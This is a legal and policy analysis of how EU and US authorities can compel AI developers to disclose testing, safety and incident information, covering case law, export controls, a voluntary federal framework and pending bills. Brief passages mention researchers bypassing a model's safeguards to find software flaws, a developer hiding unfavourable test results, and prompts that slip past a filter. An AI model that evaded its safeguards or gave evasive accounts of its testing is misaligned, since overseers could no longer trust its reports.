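Article 91 requires the letter to contain almost word for word what the Digital Services Act requires in a simple request. But in the European Commission's online text, *Article 101*, on fines, also covers a provider that "failed to comply with a request" under Article 91. The legislators seem to have combined the contents of a simple request with the consequences of a request by decision, perhaps unintentionally.

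On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first requests under Article 91, which it titled "Simple request for information". GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 companies. The request "was not as simple as the title may suggest", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU.

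A developer that does not reply can be fined under the AI Act, and the AI Office cannot change that by giving its request a mild title. A lawyer who knew the Digital Services Act might still conclude from that title that a reply was optional. A company that stayed silent and then faced a fine could therefore argue that the Commission had misled it. The argument would be stronger if the letter had mentioned only the fines for false answers, which is all Article 91 requires. It might reduce the fine, but a company would be unwise to rely on it in advance.

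The title also makes it harder to know when a company can go to court. EU courts judge a measure more by its legal effects than by its name. If a letter under Article 91 obliges the company to answer, the company can probably ask the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, to annul it. It normally has two months and ten days to do so, a period that ended in early November for the August letters. If the letter creates no obligation, the company has to wait for a fine and challenge the request then. The Commission's procedural rules don't settle whether the letter creates an obligation. They require a "decision" when the Commission wants access to a model but refer only to "requests" for documentation or information.

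A cautious company might have sued in the autumn just to protect its position, even though that would have meant starting its dealings with a new regulator in court. The AI Office could avoid this problem by stating in each letter whether the recipient must reply and whether the letter is a decision.

### HeidelbergCement and the duty to give reasons

In November 2008 the Commission began inspecting cement companies that it suspected of dividing up markets and coordinating prices. It sent HeidelbergCement, a German producer, several simple requests for information. In March 2011 the Commission adopted a formal decision with a 94-page questionnaire. The company had two weeks to answer the set of questions about its contacts and meetings, and twelve weeks to answer the other ten sets. HeidelbergCement asked for 18 more weeks. The Commission refused but did not rule out a shorter extension for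 particular questions.

The questionnaire covered a large number of transactions in twelve countries over ten years. The Commission justified it in a few lines that mentioned restrictions on imports, market-sharing, price coordination and "other anti-competitive practices" in cement and related products. The General Court criticised the wording as very general but accepted it. On appeal in 2016, the Court of Justice disagreed and annulled the Commission's decision.

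The Commission may demand only information that could help it investigate the infringement it suspects. Unless it says clearly what it suspects, neither the company nor a court can tell whether a question is necessary. The Commission does not have to reveal its evidence or give a precise legal analysis. But in this case the judges could not determine which products the investigation covered or exactly what the companies were suspected of doing, and the list of countries varied between documents.

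The timing also weakened the Commission's case. The court accepts vaguer reasons at the start of an investigation, when officials know little, but by March 2011 the Commission had been investigating for more than two years and could have given more precise ones.

HeidelbergCement gained little in practice. The Commission had already closed the investigation in July 2015 without a decision against any of the companies, according to White & Case's *Highest EU court strikes down vague and ambiguous information requests*. Going to court does not normally suspend a request, so a company usually has to answer while it sues.

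### Meta and the search terms

The request in Meta's case had a clearer purpose but covered far more material. According to *T-451/20*, a set of lecture slides on the case (Alessi, 2026), the Commission was investigating Facebook's use of data and its Marketplace service. In March 2019 it ordered Meta to produce internal documents in certain categories. Meta decided which documents fitted and sent only a few. In November the Commission instead told Meta to run a list of search terms over the files of named employees and hand over all the results.

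After six months of exchanges, the Commission issued new decisions in May 2020 that cut the number of employees covered from 58 to three. The search terms were still broad. They included "big question", "for free" and "shut down", and the Commission threatened a daily penalty of €8 million, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023). Meta sued in July but handed over almost a million documents in August.

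The General Court dismissed Meta's case in May 2023. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU General Court rules on protection of private data in competition investigations* (2023) called it the first ruling by the EU courts on requests that use digital search terms. The Commission could request documents if it could reasonably suppose, when it made the request, that they might help it establish whether Meta had broken the law. It did not have to justify each search term. The court also refused to judge the list of terms as a whole and examined only those that Meta had specifically challenged. It pointed out that even if it annulled one term, Meta would still have to search for the others. A company that wants to fight a long list therefore has to challenge it term by term.

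Meta won some protection for private material. The president of the General Court ordered a separate procedure for documents that had no connection with Meta's business and contained sensitive personal data, such as an employee's medical details. Meta could place these in a virtual data room, where the Commission would decide whether it needed them before adding any to its file. Documents that mixed business and personal information went to the Commission in the ordinary way, which the court accepted.

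Meta appealed, and in February 2026 Athanasios Rantos, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice, proposed that the court reject the appeal (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms*, 2026). He argued that a request can be necessary even if it brings in many irrelevant documents, and that judges cannot decide whether it is necessary by counting documents. His opinion does not bind the court, which was then beginning its deliberations. If the judges follow him, the Commission will have a lot of freedom in choosing search terms.

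### How much of this applies to AI

The reasoning in HeidelbergCement should apply to Article 91, because the duty to give reasons comes from the EU treaties and Article 91 uses much the same language about purpose and necessity as the competition regulation. The one large difference is that competition officials must identify a suspected infringement, whereas the AI Office only has to be assessing compliance. It could probably send every provider the same questions about copyright policy without suspecting any of them, as long as it named the duty it was checking. "To assess compliance with the AI Act" would be a much weaker statement of purpose, because it would justify almost any question.

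The court's point about timing could become more important each year. The AI Office has been talking to the leading developers since 2025 and receives model reports from those that signed the Code. If it sends one of them a vague request in 2028, it will struggle to argue that it didn't yet know what to look for. It could make that argument for longer with a company that has told it almost nothing.

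Meta's case mostly helps the AI Office. An internal message might show that engineers dropped a test because they expected a bad result, and the documentation required by Annex XI would not reveal this. The phrase "any additional information" seems broad enough to cover such messages. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that similar wording in competition cases can require companies to produce hundreds of thousands of documents, including drafts, which officials value as evidence of intent. It also pointed out that the AI Act does not directly let the Commission interview staff or search offices when supervising general-purpose models. Written requests therefore matter more to the AI Office than to competition officials, who can obtain the same messages in other ways.

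However, the AI Office has to read the documents it receives, and its unit for the riskiest models is small. The files of only three Meta managers produced almost a million documents. The office would probably do better to request the messages of two or three people from the two weeks before a launch.

The privacy ruling is harder to apply to chatbot logs. Meta's private documents came mostly from its own managers' work, whereas a request for chatbot logs would include users describing their illnesses, marriages and debts, often in the same conversations the regulator needs to see. The General Court's distinction between business documents and wholly private ones doesn't help much, since a chatbot company's business consists of those conversations. The AI Office could reduce the problem by asking Tern to remove names first, or by requesting counts instead of logs where counts are enough.

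### Companies that did not sign the Code

In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission promised signatories increased trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information and to supply more detail, according to Christoph. Non-signatories may also face more demands for access to their models, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. The Commission also has a channel through which they should report how they intend to comply.

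Meta is the best-known developer that refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Code does demand more than the text of the Act in places, such as the five-day deadline for reporting a theft of weights.

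Companies that don't sign the voluntary code face extra requests largely because the AI Office gets no model report from them, although the requests could look like a punishment for not signing. The missing report justifies questions that replace it, but not questions that go well beyond what the AI Office would want from a signatory with a similar model. A company's refusal to sign is not evidence of a breach, and the AI Office would still have to show why it needed each piece of additional information. Meta has already spent years in court over a request for documents, so it would be an obvious candidate to test these limits.

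### A model request for evaluation results

Suppose Tern, which has not signed the Code, released Tern 2, a model with systemic risk, on 1 July 2026. The AI Office wants to know how Tern tested whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The left-hand column below contains a draft letter, including some wording that an official might use but shouldn't. The verdicts assume that the courts apply the competition cases to Article 91.

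| Wording | Would it survive a challenge? |
|---|---|
| "The Commission makes this request under Article 91(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. You are obliged to reply." | **Yes.** The second sentence removes the doubt that "simple request" creates. |
| "Its purpose is to assess your compliance with the AI Act." | **Probably not.** Nobody could tell from this which questions are necessary. |
| "Its purpose is to assess whether you evaluated Tern 2 for biological weapons risks, as Article 55(1) requires." | **Yes.** It names the model, the risk and the duty. |
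| "Provide the parts of your technical documentation that describe these evaluations and their results." | **Yes.** Tern already had to write them. |
| "For each such test between 1 March and 30 June 2026, state the version tested, the safeguards switched on, the number of attempts and the number of harmful answers." | **Yes.** Each item helps to show whether the evaluation was adequate. |
| "Provide 50 answers from each test, chosen at random, and explain how you chose them. Contact us first to agree a secure method of transfer." | **Probably.** Signatories supply at least five, so the AI Office should explain that it wants enough to check the reported rate. |
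| "Provide all staff messages since 2024 containing 'test', 'risk' or 'launch'." | **Doubtful.** Meta lost over similarly common terms, but only three people's files were at stake. |
| "Provide messages about these tests from the three managers who approved the release, sent between 15 and 30 June 2026." | **Probably.** They could show whether managers knew of bad results. |
| "Provide any other relevant information." | **No.** Article 91 requires the letter to specify what it wants. |
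| "Reply within four weeks. You may request an extension, with reasons, before then." | **Yes**, unless Tern can show that the work would take much longer. |
| "The Commission may fine you under Article 101 for failing to reply, or for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply." | **Yes.** The Act does not require the warning about failing to reply, but it would defeat a claim that Tern thought the letter was optional. |

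The narrower wording is also more likely to produce a useful answer. If the AI Office asked Tern for "information on safety testing", Tern could truthfully respond with forty pages about its procedures and no results. A question about the number of attempts and harmful answers calls for two figures, and the AI Office would notice if either was missing.

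## What United States authorities can demand

No American regulator has a power like Article 91. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general AI law for a regulator to enforce. Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations complained in a September letter to the Senate that developers' commitments to transparency were "ultimately only voluntary" (published by the campaign group ARI, 2026). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations on a safety bill had stopped making progress.

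A federal official who wants to know how Tern tested its chatbot therefore has to find an older law that covers the question. Some of these laws are powerful, but they deal with consumer deception, exports or national defence, so the official has to connect the question to one of those subjects.

### Civil investigative demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates unfair or deceptive business practices. Its main tool is the civil investigative demand, an order to produce documents, answer written questions or give testimony. Section 20 of the FTC Act requires each demand to state the conduct under investigation and the law it may have broken, and a commissioner must sign it. In November 2023 the Commission authorised its staff to use these demands in investigations of AI products for ten years.

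The FTC had already sent one to OpenAI, a 20-page document that The Washington Post published in July 2023. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had handled personal data unfairly or deceptively, and whether its products had harmed consumers, including by damaging their reputations. It asked 49 questions, many with several parts, and made 17 requests for documents. OpenAI had to explain where it got its training data, how it assessed risks before releasing a model, and what it did about complaints that ChatGPT had made false statements about real people. The FTC also asked about a bug in March 2023 that had shown some users other people's payment details. Although the investigation was about consumer protection, the questions covered design details, evaluation results and operating details.

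By the end of 2025 the FTC had announced neither a complaint against OpenAI nor a settlement. This does not show whether the demand worked, because the FTC investigates in private and often says nothing when it closes a case. OpenAI may have answered every question. But other regulators and the public learned almost nothing about what the FTC found, though they learned a lot about what it wanted to know.

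A company that objects to an FTC demand must first discuss its objections with the agency's staff. It can then petition the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand, normally within 20 days. The FTC publishes these petitions, so filing one may reveal an investigation that was not public. If a company doesn't answer the demand, the FTC cannot fine it and has to ask a federal court to order compliance. The company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the court. Under EU rules, by contrast, the European Commission can fine an unresponsive developer without going to court first.

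### Orders under section 6(b)

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission require companies to file special reports about their business and practices. The FTC uses this power mostly to study industries, and it doesn't have to suspect any of the companies of breaking the law.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions by imitating a friend or confidant: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how the companies made money from users' engagement, how they designed and approved characters, and how they tested for harm before and after release, particularly harm to children. It also asked what they told parents, how they enforced age limits and what they did with personal information from conversations.

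Many of these are operating details that neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 specifically requires a developer to record. A request for existing documents would turn up nothing if the company had never recorded them, but a 6(b) order can require it to write a new report. If Tern received such an order, it might have to work out for the first time how many of its users were children.

These studies are slow. The FTC had published no findings on companion chatbots by the end of 2025. Its study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies took a year, from January 2024 to January 2025, and its study of social media and video services took almost four, from December 2020 to September 2024. A chatbot company may replace its model several times in that period, so the published report is likely to describe products that people no longer use. The FTC can open an investigation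 sooner if the companies' answers point to a breach.

The Paperwork Reduction Act also generally requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more companies, so the FTC tends to stop at nine. The AI Office, by contrast, sent its first requests to more than 30.

### The Morton Salt test

When a company resists a demand, courts apply the test from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), a dispute over section 6(b). The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices and later told them to file reports showing they had obeyed. The producers called this a fishing expedition. The Supreme Court sided with the Commission and set three conditions. The agency must have authority to conduct the inquiry, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

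The court compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects a crime or because it wants to be sure there hasn't been one. This standard is much easier to satisfy than the European test in HeidelbergCement, where the Commission lost because it had not said clearly what it suspected. If an American agency told Tern it wanted to check compliance with a law the agency enforces, a court would probably accept that purpose. The agency would still have to describe the documents it wanted, and a request for "any other relevant information" might well be too indefinite.

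A company can also argue that a demand is too burdensome. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a federal appeals court held that the company must prove this by showing that complying would seriously disrupt its normal operations. Tern would struggle to show that if it had the staff and software to search its own files. Its lawyers would usually achieve more by negotiating with the FTC over dates and search terms.

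Courts sometimes block a demand. In May 2025 the FTC sent one to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog that had reported on advertisements beside extremist posts on the social network X. The FTC was investigating whether critics of sites like X had organised advertising boycotts. Media Matters sued without waiting for the FTC to go to court, and in August Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand while the case continued. She found that Media Matters would probably succeed in showing that the FTC was retaliating against it for its reporting, which the First Amendment protects. That autumn an appeals court refused to suspend her order.

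The successful objection was to the FTC's motive, so the ruling might help a developer that is in a public quarrel with the administration and can show that the demand was punishment for what it had said. It would not help an ordinary developer withhold embarrassing test results.

### State attorneys general and Congress

State attorneys general can issue similar demands under their own consumer protection laws. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, sent civil investigative demands to Meta and Character.AI while investigating whether they had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Courts can block these demands too. In May 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped Paxton from enforcing an earlier demand against Media Matters, again because the demand appeared to be retaliation.

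California's attorney general can also issue subpoenas when investigating possible breaches of state law, and could probably use them to obtain the full assessments of internal use that SB 53 lets developers summarise. But the attorney general would first need some reason to open an investigation, and a summary that left out unfavourable findings would not provide one.

Members of Congress often begin with letters. In December 2025, Senators Katie Britt and Brian Schatz and several colleagues wrote to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. According to the Office of Senator Katie Britt's *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025), they asked the companies to commit to publishing timely and consistent information about new models and studying how chatbots affect users' emotional well-being. The companies had no legal duty to reply.

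A committee can issue a subpoena instead. The committee needs a valid legislative purpose, which is easy to show when Congress is considering several AI bills, but it does not have to suspect anyone of a breach. If the company refuses, the committee has to either seek a finding of contempt, which depends on prosecutors, or go to court. Either can take longer than the two years a Congress lasts.

The EU's AI Office could simply cite Article 55 if it wanted to know how Tern tested its chatbot for help with biological weapons. An American authority would have to find a connection:

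| Power | Could it reach Tern's biological weapons tests? |
|---|---|
| FTC civil investigative demand | Probably, if Tern has told customers that its chatbot refuses such requests. The FTC could investigate whether that is true. |
| FTC order under section 6(b) | Yes, without any suspicion, but probably as part of a long study of several companies. |
| State attorney general's demand | Probably, on similar consumer protection grounds, or in California to check whether Tern followed its published framework. |
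| Congressional subpoena | Yes, if a committee responsible for the subject is considering legislation on it. |

Tern could weaken the FTC's grounds by making fewer public claims about safety, because investigators would have fewer statements to test. They could still argue that selling a dangerous product was unfair.

### The reporting duty of 2023

For about a year the federal government had a reporting power designed for AI. President Biden's order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, October 2023) invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies developing models with more than 10^26 training operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the work from intruders, who held the model weights, and the results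 of adversarial tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had begun to compel these reports. That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule under which developers would report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The follow-up questions would have given it a power close to the one in Article 91, because officials could have read a report and then asked about anything missing.

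The department never finished the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. No court had decided whether the Defense Production Act could support a standing duty to report on commercial AI, and a developer would probably have challenged the permanent rule. Its reporting threshold was the one California later adopted, and it would have become outdated in the same way.

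### The voluntary framework

Trump signed his own order on testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could show unreleased models to the government. Trump had postponed an earlier ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's lead in technology, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press.

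The National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their ability to attack or defend computers. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The government must meet requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by staff. Under section 3(c) of the order, none of this can be read as requiring developers to get a licence.

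The framework could let officials learn a great deal about how well a model breaks into computers, because they can test it themselves. They would learn much less about other subjects. The order does not provide for developers to hand over training records, their own test results or incident logs. A model that was very good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking might not qualify as a covered model.

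### Export controls as a substitute

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department did this by sending the company an "is-informed letter", a notice to one firm that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

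According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, another American company had told officials that researchers could bypass safeguards and get the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. By this account, the government already knew what was wrong and wanted Anthropic to fix it.

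The department first eased the controls on 26 June, when it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Its letter also recorded that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

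The order did not require any documents, but a company that applies for an export licence has to describe the product and its customers, and false statements in the application are punishable under export rules. The department could also have kept the models offline until Anthropic satisfied its officials, and a company losing sales every day has a stronger reason to answer quickly than one waiting for the FTC to go to court.

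But the legal basis looks weak. Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence if an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching foreign military intelligence services. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but it calls a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person unprecedented.

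The government also had to treat use of a model over the internet as an export. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if the customer received no code or technology, and it had left that advice on its website. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, which there would be little need for if the department already had that authority.

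No court has settled these questions. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but after Lutnick withdrew it, a judge had much less to decide. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out that officials had not published the order, so the public could not read the government's reasoning. In July the department's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the measure and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

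### What the government would not release

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with several technology companies in Washington. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House did not plan to publish it. Also on 4 August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats demanded to know how officials judged whether a model was a security risk, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

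Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It wanted to know what the framework contained, which companies took part and what legal authority the government relied on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement later that month. But on 30 October the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

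Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of records that officials sent with the refusal. The index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. A seven-page draft executive order from May is the only record the government identified about legal authority. The other 28 records are emails and a letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. The government's grounds for withholding the records included national security, confidential business information and the privacy of its own deliberations.

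The government said it had compiled the names of trusted partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House's cyber office. Developers had therefore been giving officials commercially sensitive information that no AI statute required. The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners well after they had withdrawn the export controls.

### Is it licensing?

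Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article on the framework, calls it a de facto licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare in October, he pointed out that nobody outside knew which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

Conner argues more fully for the Center for American Progress that the steps together created a licence, though no single step did. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else can have it. Its treatment of Anthropic showed what could happen to a company that displeased it. After OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6, officials gave it a "green light" for a wide release on 8 July. He worries that such a system would let a president favour his allies in secret, for example by approving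 early access for one political party before an election and refusing it to the other.

Some people with different politics agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted the day OpenAI restricted its model, called the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

Others read the order differently. The ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) praised the order for rejecting mandatory licences but warned that classified tests and federal decisions could turn into gatekeeping. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued that section 3(c) had ruled out an agency that approves AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Both appeared in early June, before the export order. A supporter of their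 view could now add that Commerce acted against Anthropic under a separate law, over a specific security problem, and stopped after 18 days. Conner concedes that another administration might have taken similar action over Mythos.

The evidence is stronger for early access than for general release. The index of withheld records confirms that officials approved lists of early customers for months. Nobody has shown that officials would stop a developer that ignored the framework and released a covered model to everyone, but developers have good reason not to test this. The government could settle much of the argument by publishing seven pages.

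The framework is a poor way to get information. A licensing law normally lists what an applicant must submit and lets the applicant challenge a refusal in court. Under the framework, no public rule limits what officials may ask a developer for, and officials have no ordinary sanction for a vague or incomplete answer. They can accept it or threaten to take the product off the market, which would be out of proportion to a missing table of test results.

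### Bills before Congress

Several bills would replace this improvised system, and they differ in what the government would receive.

Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the government access to covered models. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the National Security Agency would share guidance based on its tests, but developers would not need approval to release a model or have to fix problems the tests found. The bill defines covered models by what they can do, with no computing-power threshold. This would avoid the problem California has with the Claude models, but someone would have to test a model to know whether the law applied to it.

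A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes furthest. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and fine companies that did not comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Developers would have to supply information to the department, as ARI's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* notes, and under the bill officials could request material including source code, training data and model weights. Officials could then check a company's account against the model itself, but they would also have to guard copies of some of the industry's most valuable files. The bill has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025.

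Bills in the House of Representatives rely more on reports. An early draft of the Great American AI Act, a broad proposal from June 2026, would establish the Commerce Department's testing centre in statute and have it write voluntary guidelines, according to the Office of Representative Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would shorten the deadline for incident reports from the earlier draft's 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. The act would also create a public register of large frontier developers and make them disclose their owners.

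The Office of Representative Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover more incidents than SB 53 does. Its text includes unauthorised access, and according to the commentary, three of its four triggers require no harm. A theft of Tern's weights that injured nobody would therefore probably be reportable in Washington, as it is under the EU's Code of Practice. The Office of Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* would leave more to officials, with the Commerce Department deciding by regulation which developers and models pose enough risk to be covered.

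In September senators discussed a power closer to Article 91. It would let the commerce secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The developer would have to show that it had been careful, and officials could choose their own questions without knowing in advance which document contained the bad news. The wider negotiations stalled that month.

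That same month Senators Schatz and Britt joined Chris Coons and James Lankford in proposing a transparency bill. The FTC would enforce the bill's disclosure requirements, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). Even fairly short required disclosures would help the FTC, because it could investigate a developer for leaving something out without first finding an advertisement that the omission made misleading.

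Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would need evidence about the model's abilities and safeguards, and the developer would hold most of it. The government's ability to block a model would therefore depend heavily on how much information the draft let it demand beforehand. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part.

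Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

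## The reasons companies give for withholding information

A developer that receives a valid request may still argue that it need not answer in full. It might say that the material is a trade secret, that thieves could steal it from the regulator, that answering could incriminate the company or reveal its lawyers' advice, that the state is forcing it to speak, or that complying would cost too much. Most of these objections justify keeping information from the public but not from a regulator. Legal advice is the main exception, because a company can often withhold it from regulators too.

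### Trade secrets

Suppose Tern spent two years and $80 million finding the mixture of training data that makes its chatbot good at medicine. A competitor that learned the mixture could skip all the failed experiments. A patent would not help much, since Tern would have to publish the mixture to get one. If the mixture leaked, a court could not undo what competitors had learned. Tern therefore has reason to worry about every extra copy of this information, including one held by a regulator.

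The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive, protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information can have commercial value if its unlawful disclosure would harm the owner's business. Tern could therefore argue that even a poor safety score is a trade secret, because customers might leave if they saw it.

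But the directive doesn't let Tern refuse a regulator. It doesn't affect laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities, and it treats disclosures required by law as lawful. Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets they obtain, including source code. They may request only what is strictly necessary, must guard it against intruders and must delete it when they no longer need it.

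Margoni and King (2026) describe the AI Act as a tiered system, in which sensitive information goes to a small audience in confidence and information the public needs goes to everyone. They add that Article 78 does not protect information in the cases listed in Article 5 of the directive, which include revealing misconduct to protect the public interest. If Tern's file showed that managers had hidden a dangerous fault, Tern could not count on Article 78 to keep that confidential, although the courts have yet to decide how far the exception goes.

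Other industries have given regulators secret test data for decades. A world trade rule, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Legal framework*, requires governments to protect the data that makers of new medicines and farm chemicals submit for approval. Governments may disclose it only where necessary to protect the public, or if they have taken steps to prevent unfair commercial use. The rule does not mention AI, but it shows that regulators can supervise companies while keeping their data secret.

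The University of Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) also argues that developers should disclose their secrets to the authority, which should be required to keep them confidential. It cites Article 9 of the directive and *RegioJet*, where the EU's Court of Justice accepted that national courts can limit access to sensitive evidence to a small group of people. *RegioJet* is the better example, because Article 9 concerns lawsuits over stolen or misused secrets and creates no procedure for regulators.

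The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it destroys one. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had spent more than $23 million producing safety data that it filed with the Environmental Protection Agency to register its products, and it objected when the agency planned to use and publish the data. Whether Monsanto could seek compensation depended on what the law promised when it filed. The statute guaranteed confidentiality between 1972 and 1978, so the company could seek compensation if the agency published data filed in those years. It had no claim for data filed after 1978, because by then it knew that the agency might publish the data and filed anyway in order to sell pesticides.

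In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists if this might reduce health risks. The court found that the law took the companies' property without compensation. The lead opinion distinguished *Monsanto* because Massachusetts offered the companies nothing of value in return, only the chance to go on selling a lawful product.

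An American chatbot company is closer to the tobacco firms than to Monsanto because it doesn't need a licence to sell its product, so a state that made Tern publish its exact data mixture would run a real legal risk. But the danger in *Reilly* came from publication, so the case gives little help to a company that wants to withhold its data mixture from officials who will keep it confidential.

Tern's lawyers would then worry that a competitor could get Tern's file from the agency through a freedom of information request. The Supreme Court made this much less likely in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the annual food stamp sales of individual shops. Courts had previously let the government withhold business information only with proof that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped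 that requirement, so the government can now withhold commercial information that its owner keeps private, at least if officials promised to keep it private too. A separate statute exempts from disclosure what the Federal Trade Commission obtains through its investigative demands.

California goes further for AI by exempting both incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from its public records law. Only staff who need to know may read the reports on internal use. Officials can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets.

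European companies can be less certain that what they file will stay confidential. In 2020 the Court of Justice allowed the European Medicines Agency to release a clinical study report filed by PTC Therapeutics, because the company had not explained how releasing specific passages would harm it. Tern would be wise to write that explanation when it files a document, while its engineers still remember why each passage matters.

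### Security

A regulator that collects files from every leading developer becomes an attractive target for hackers. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency revealed that hackers had accessed documents Pfizer and BioNTech had filed about their Covid vaccine. Some of the documents later appeared online, and the agency said the hackers had altered some correspondence before releasing it. The companies' own security could not have prevented this. If thieves took Tern's weights from a government server, they could run the model without its filters, and Tern could not recall it.

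Even a few test details can be dangerous. Anyone with a list of the twelve prompts that got past Tern's filter could use them until Tern fixes the fault. Other companies' models may have the same weakness, so keeping the list secret could protect those models as well as Tern's reputation.

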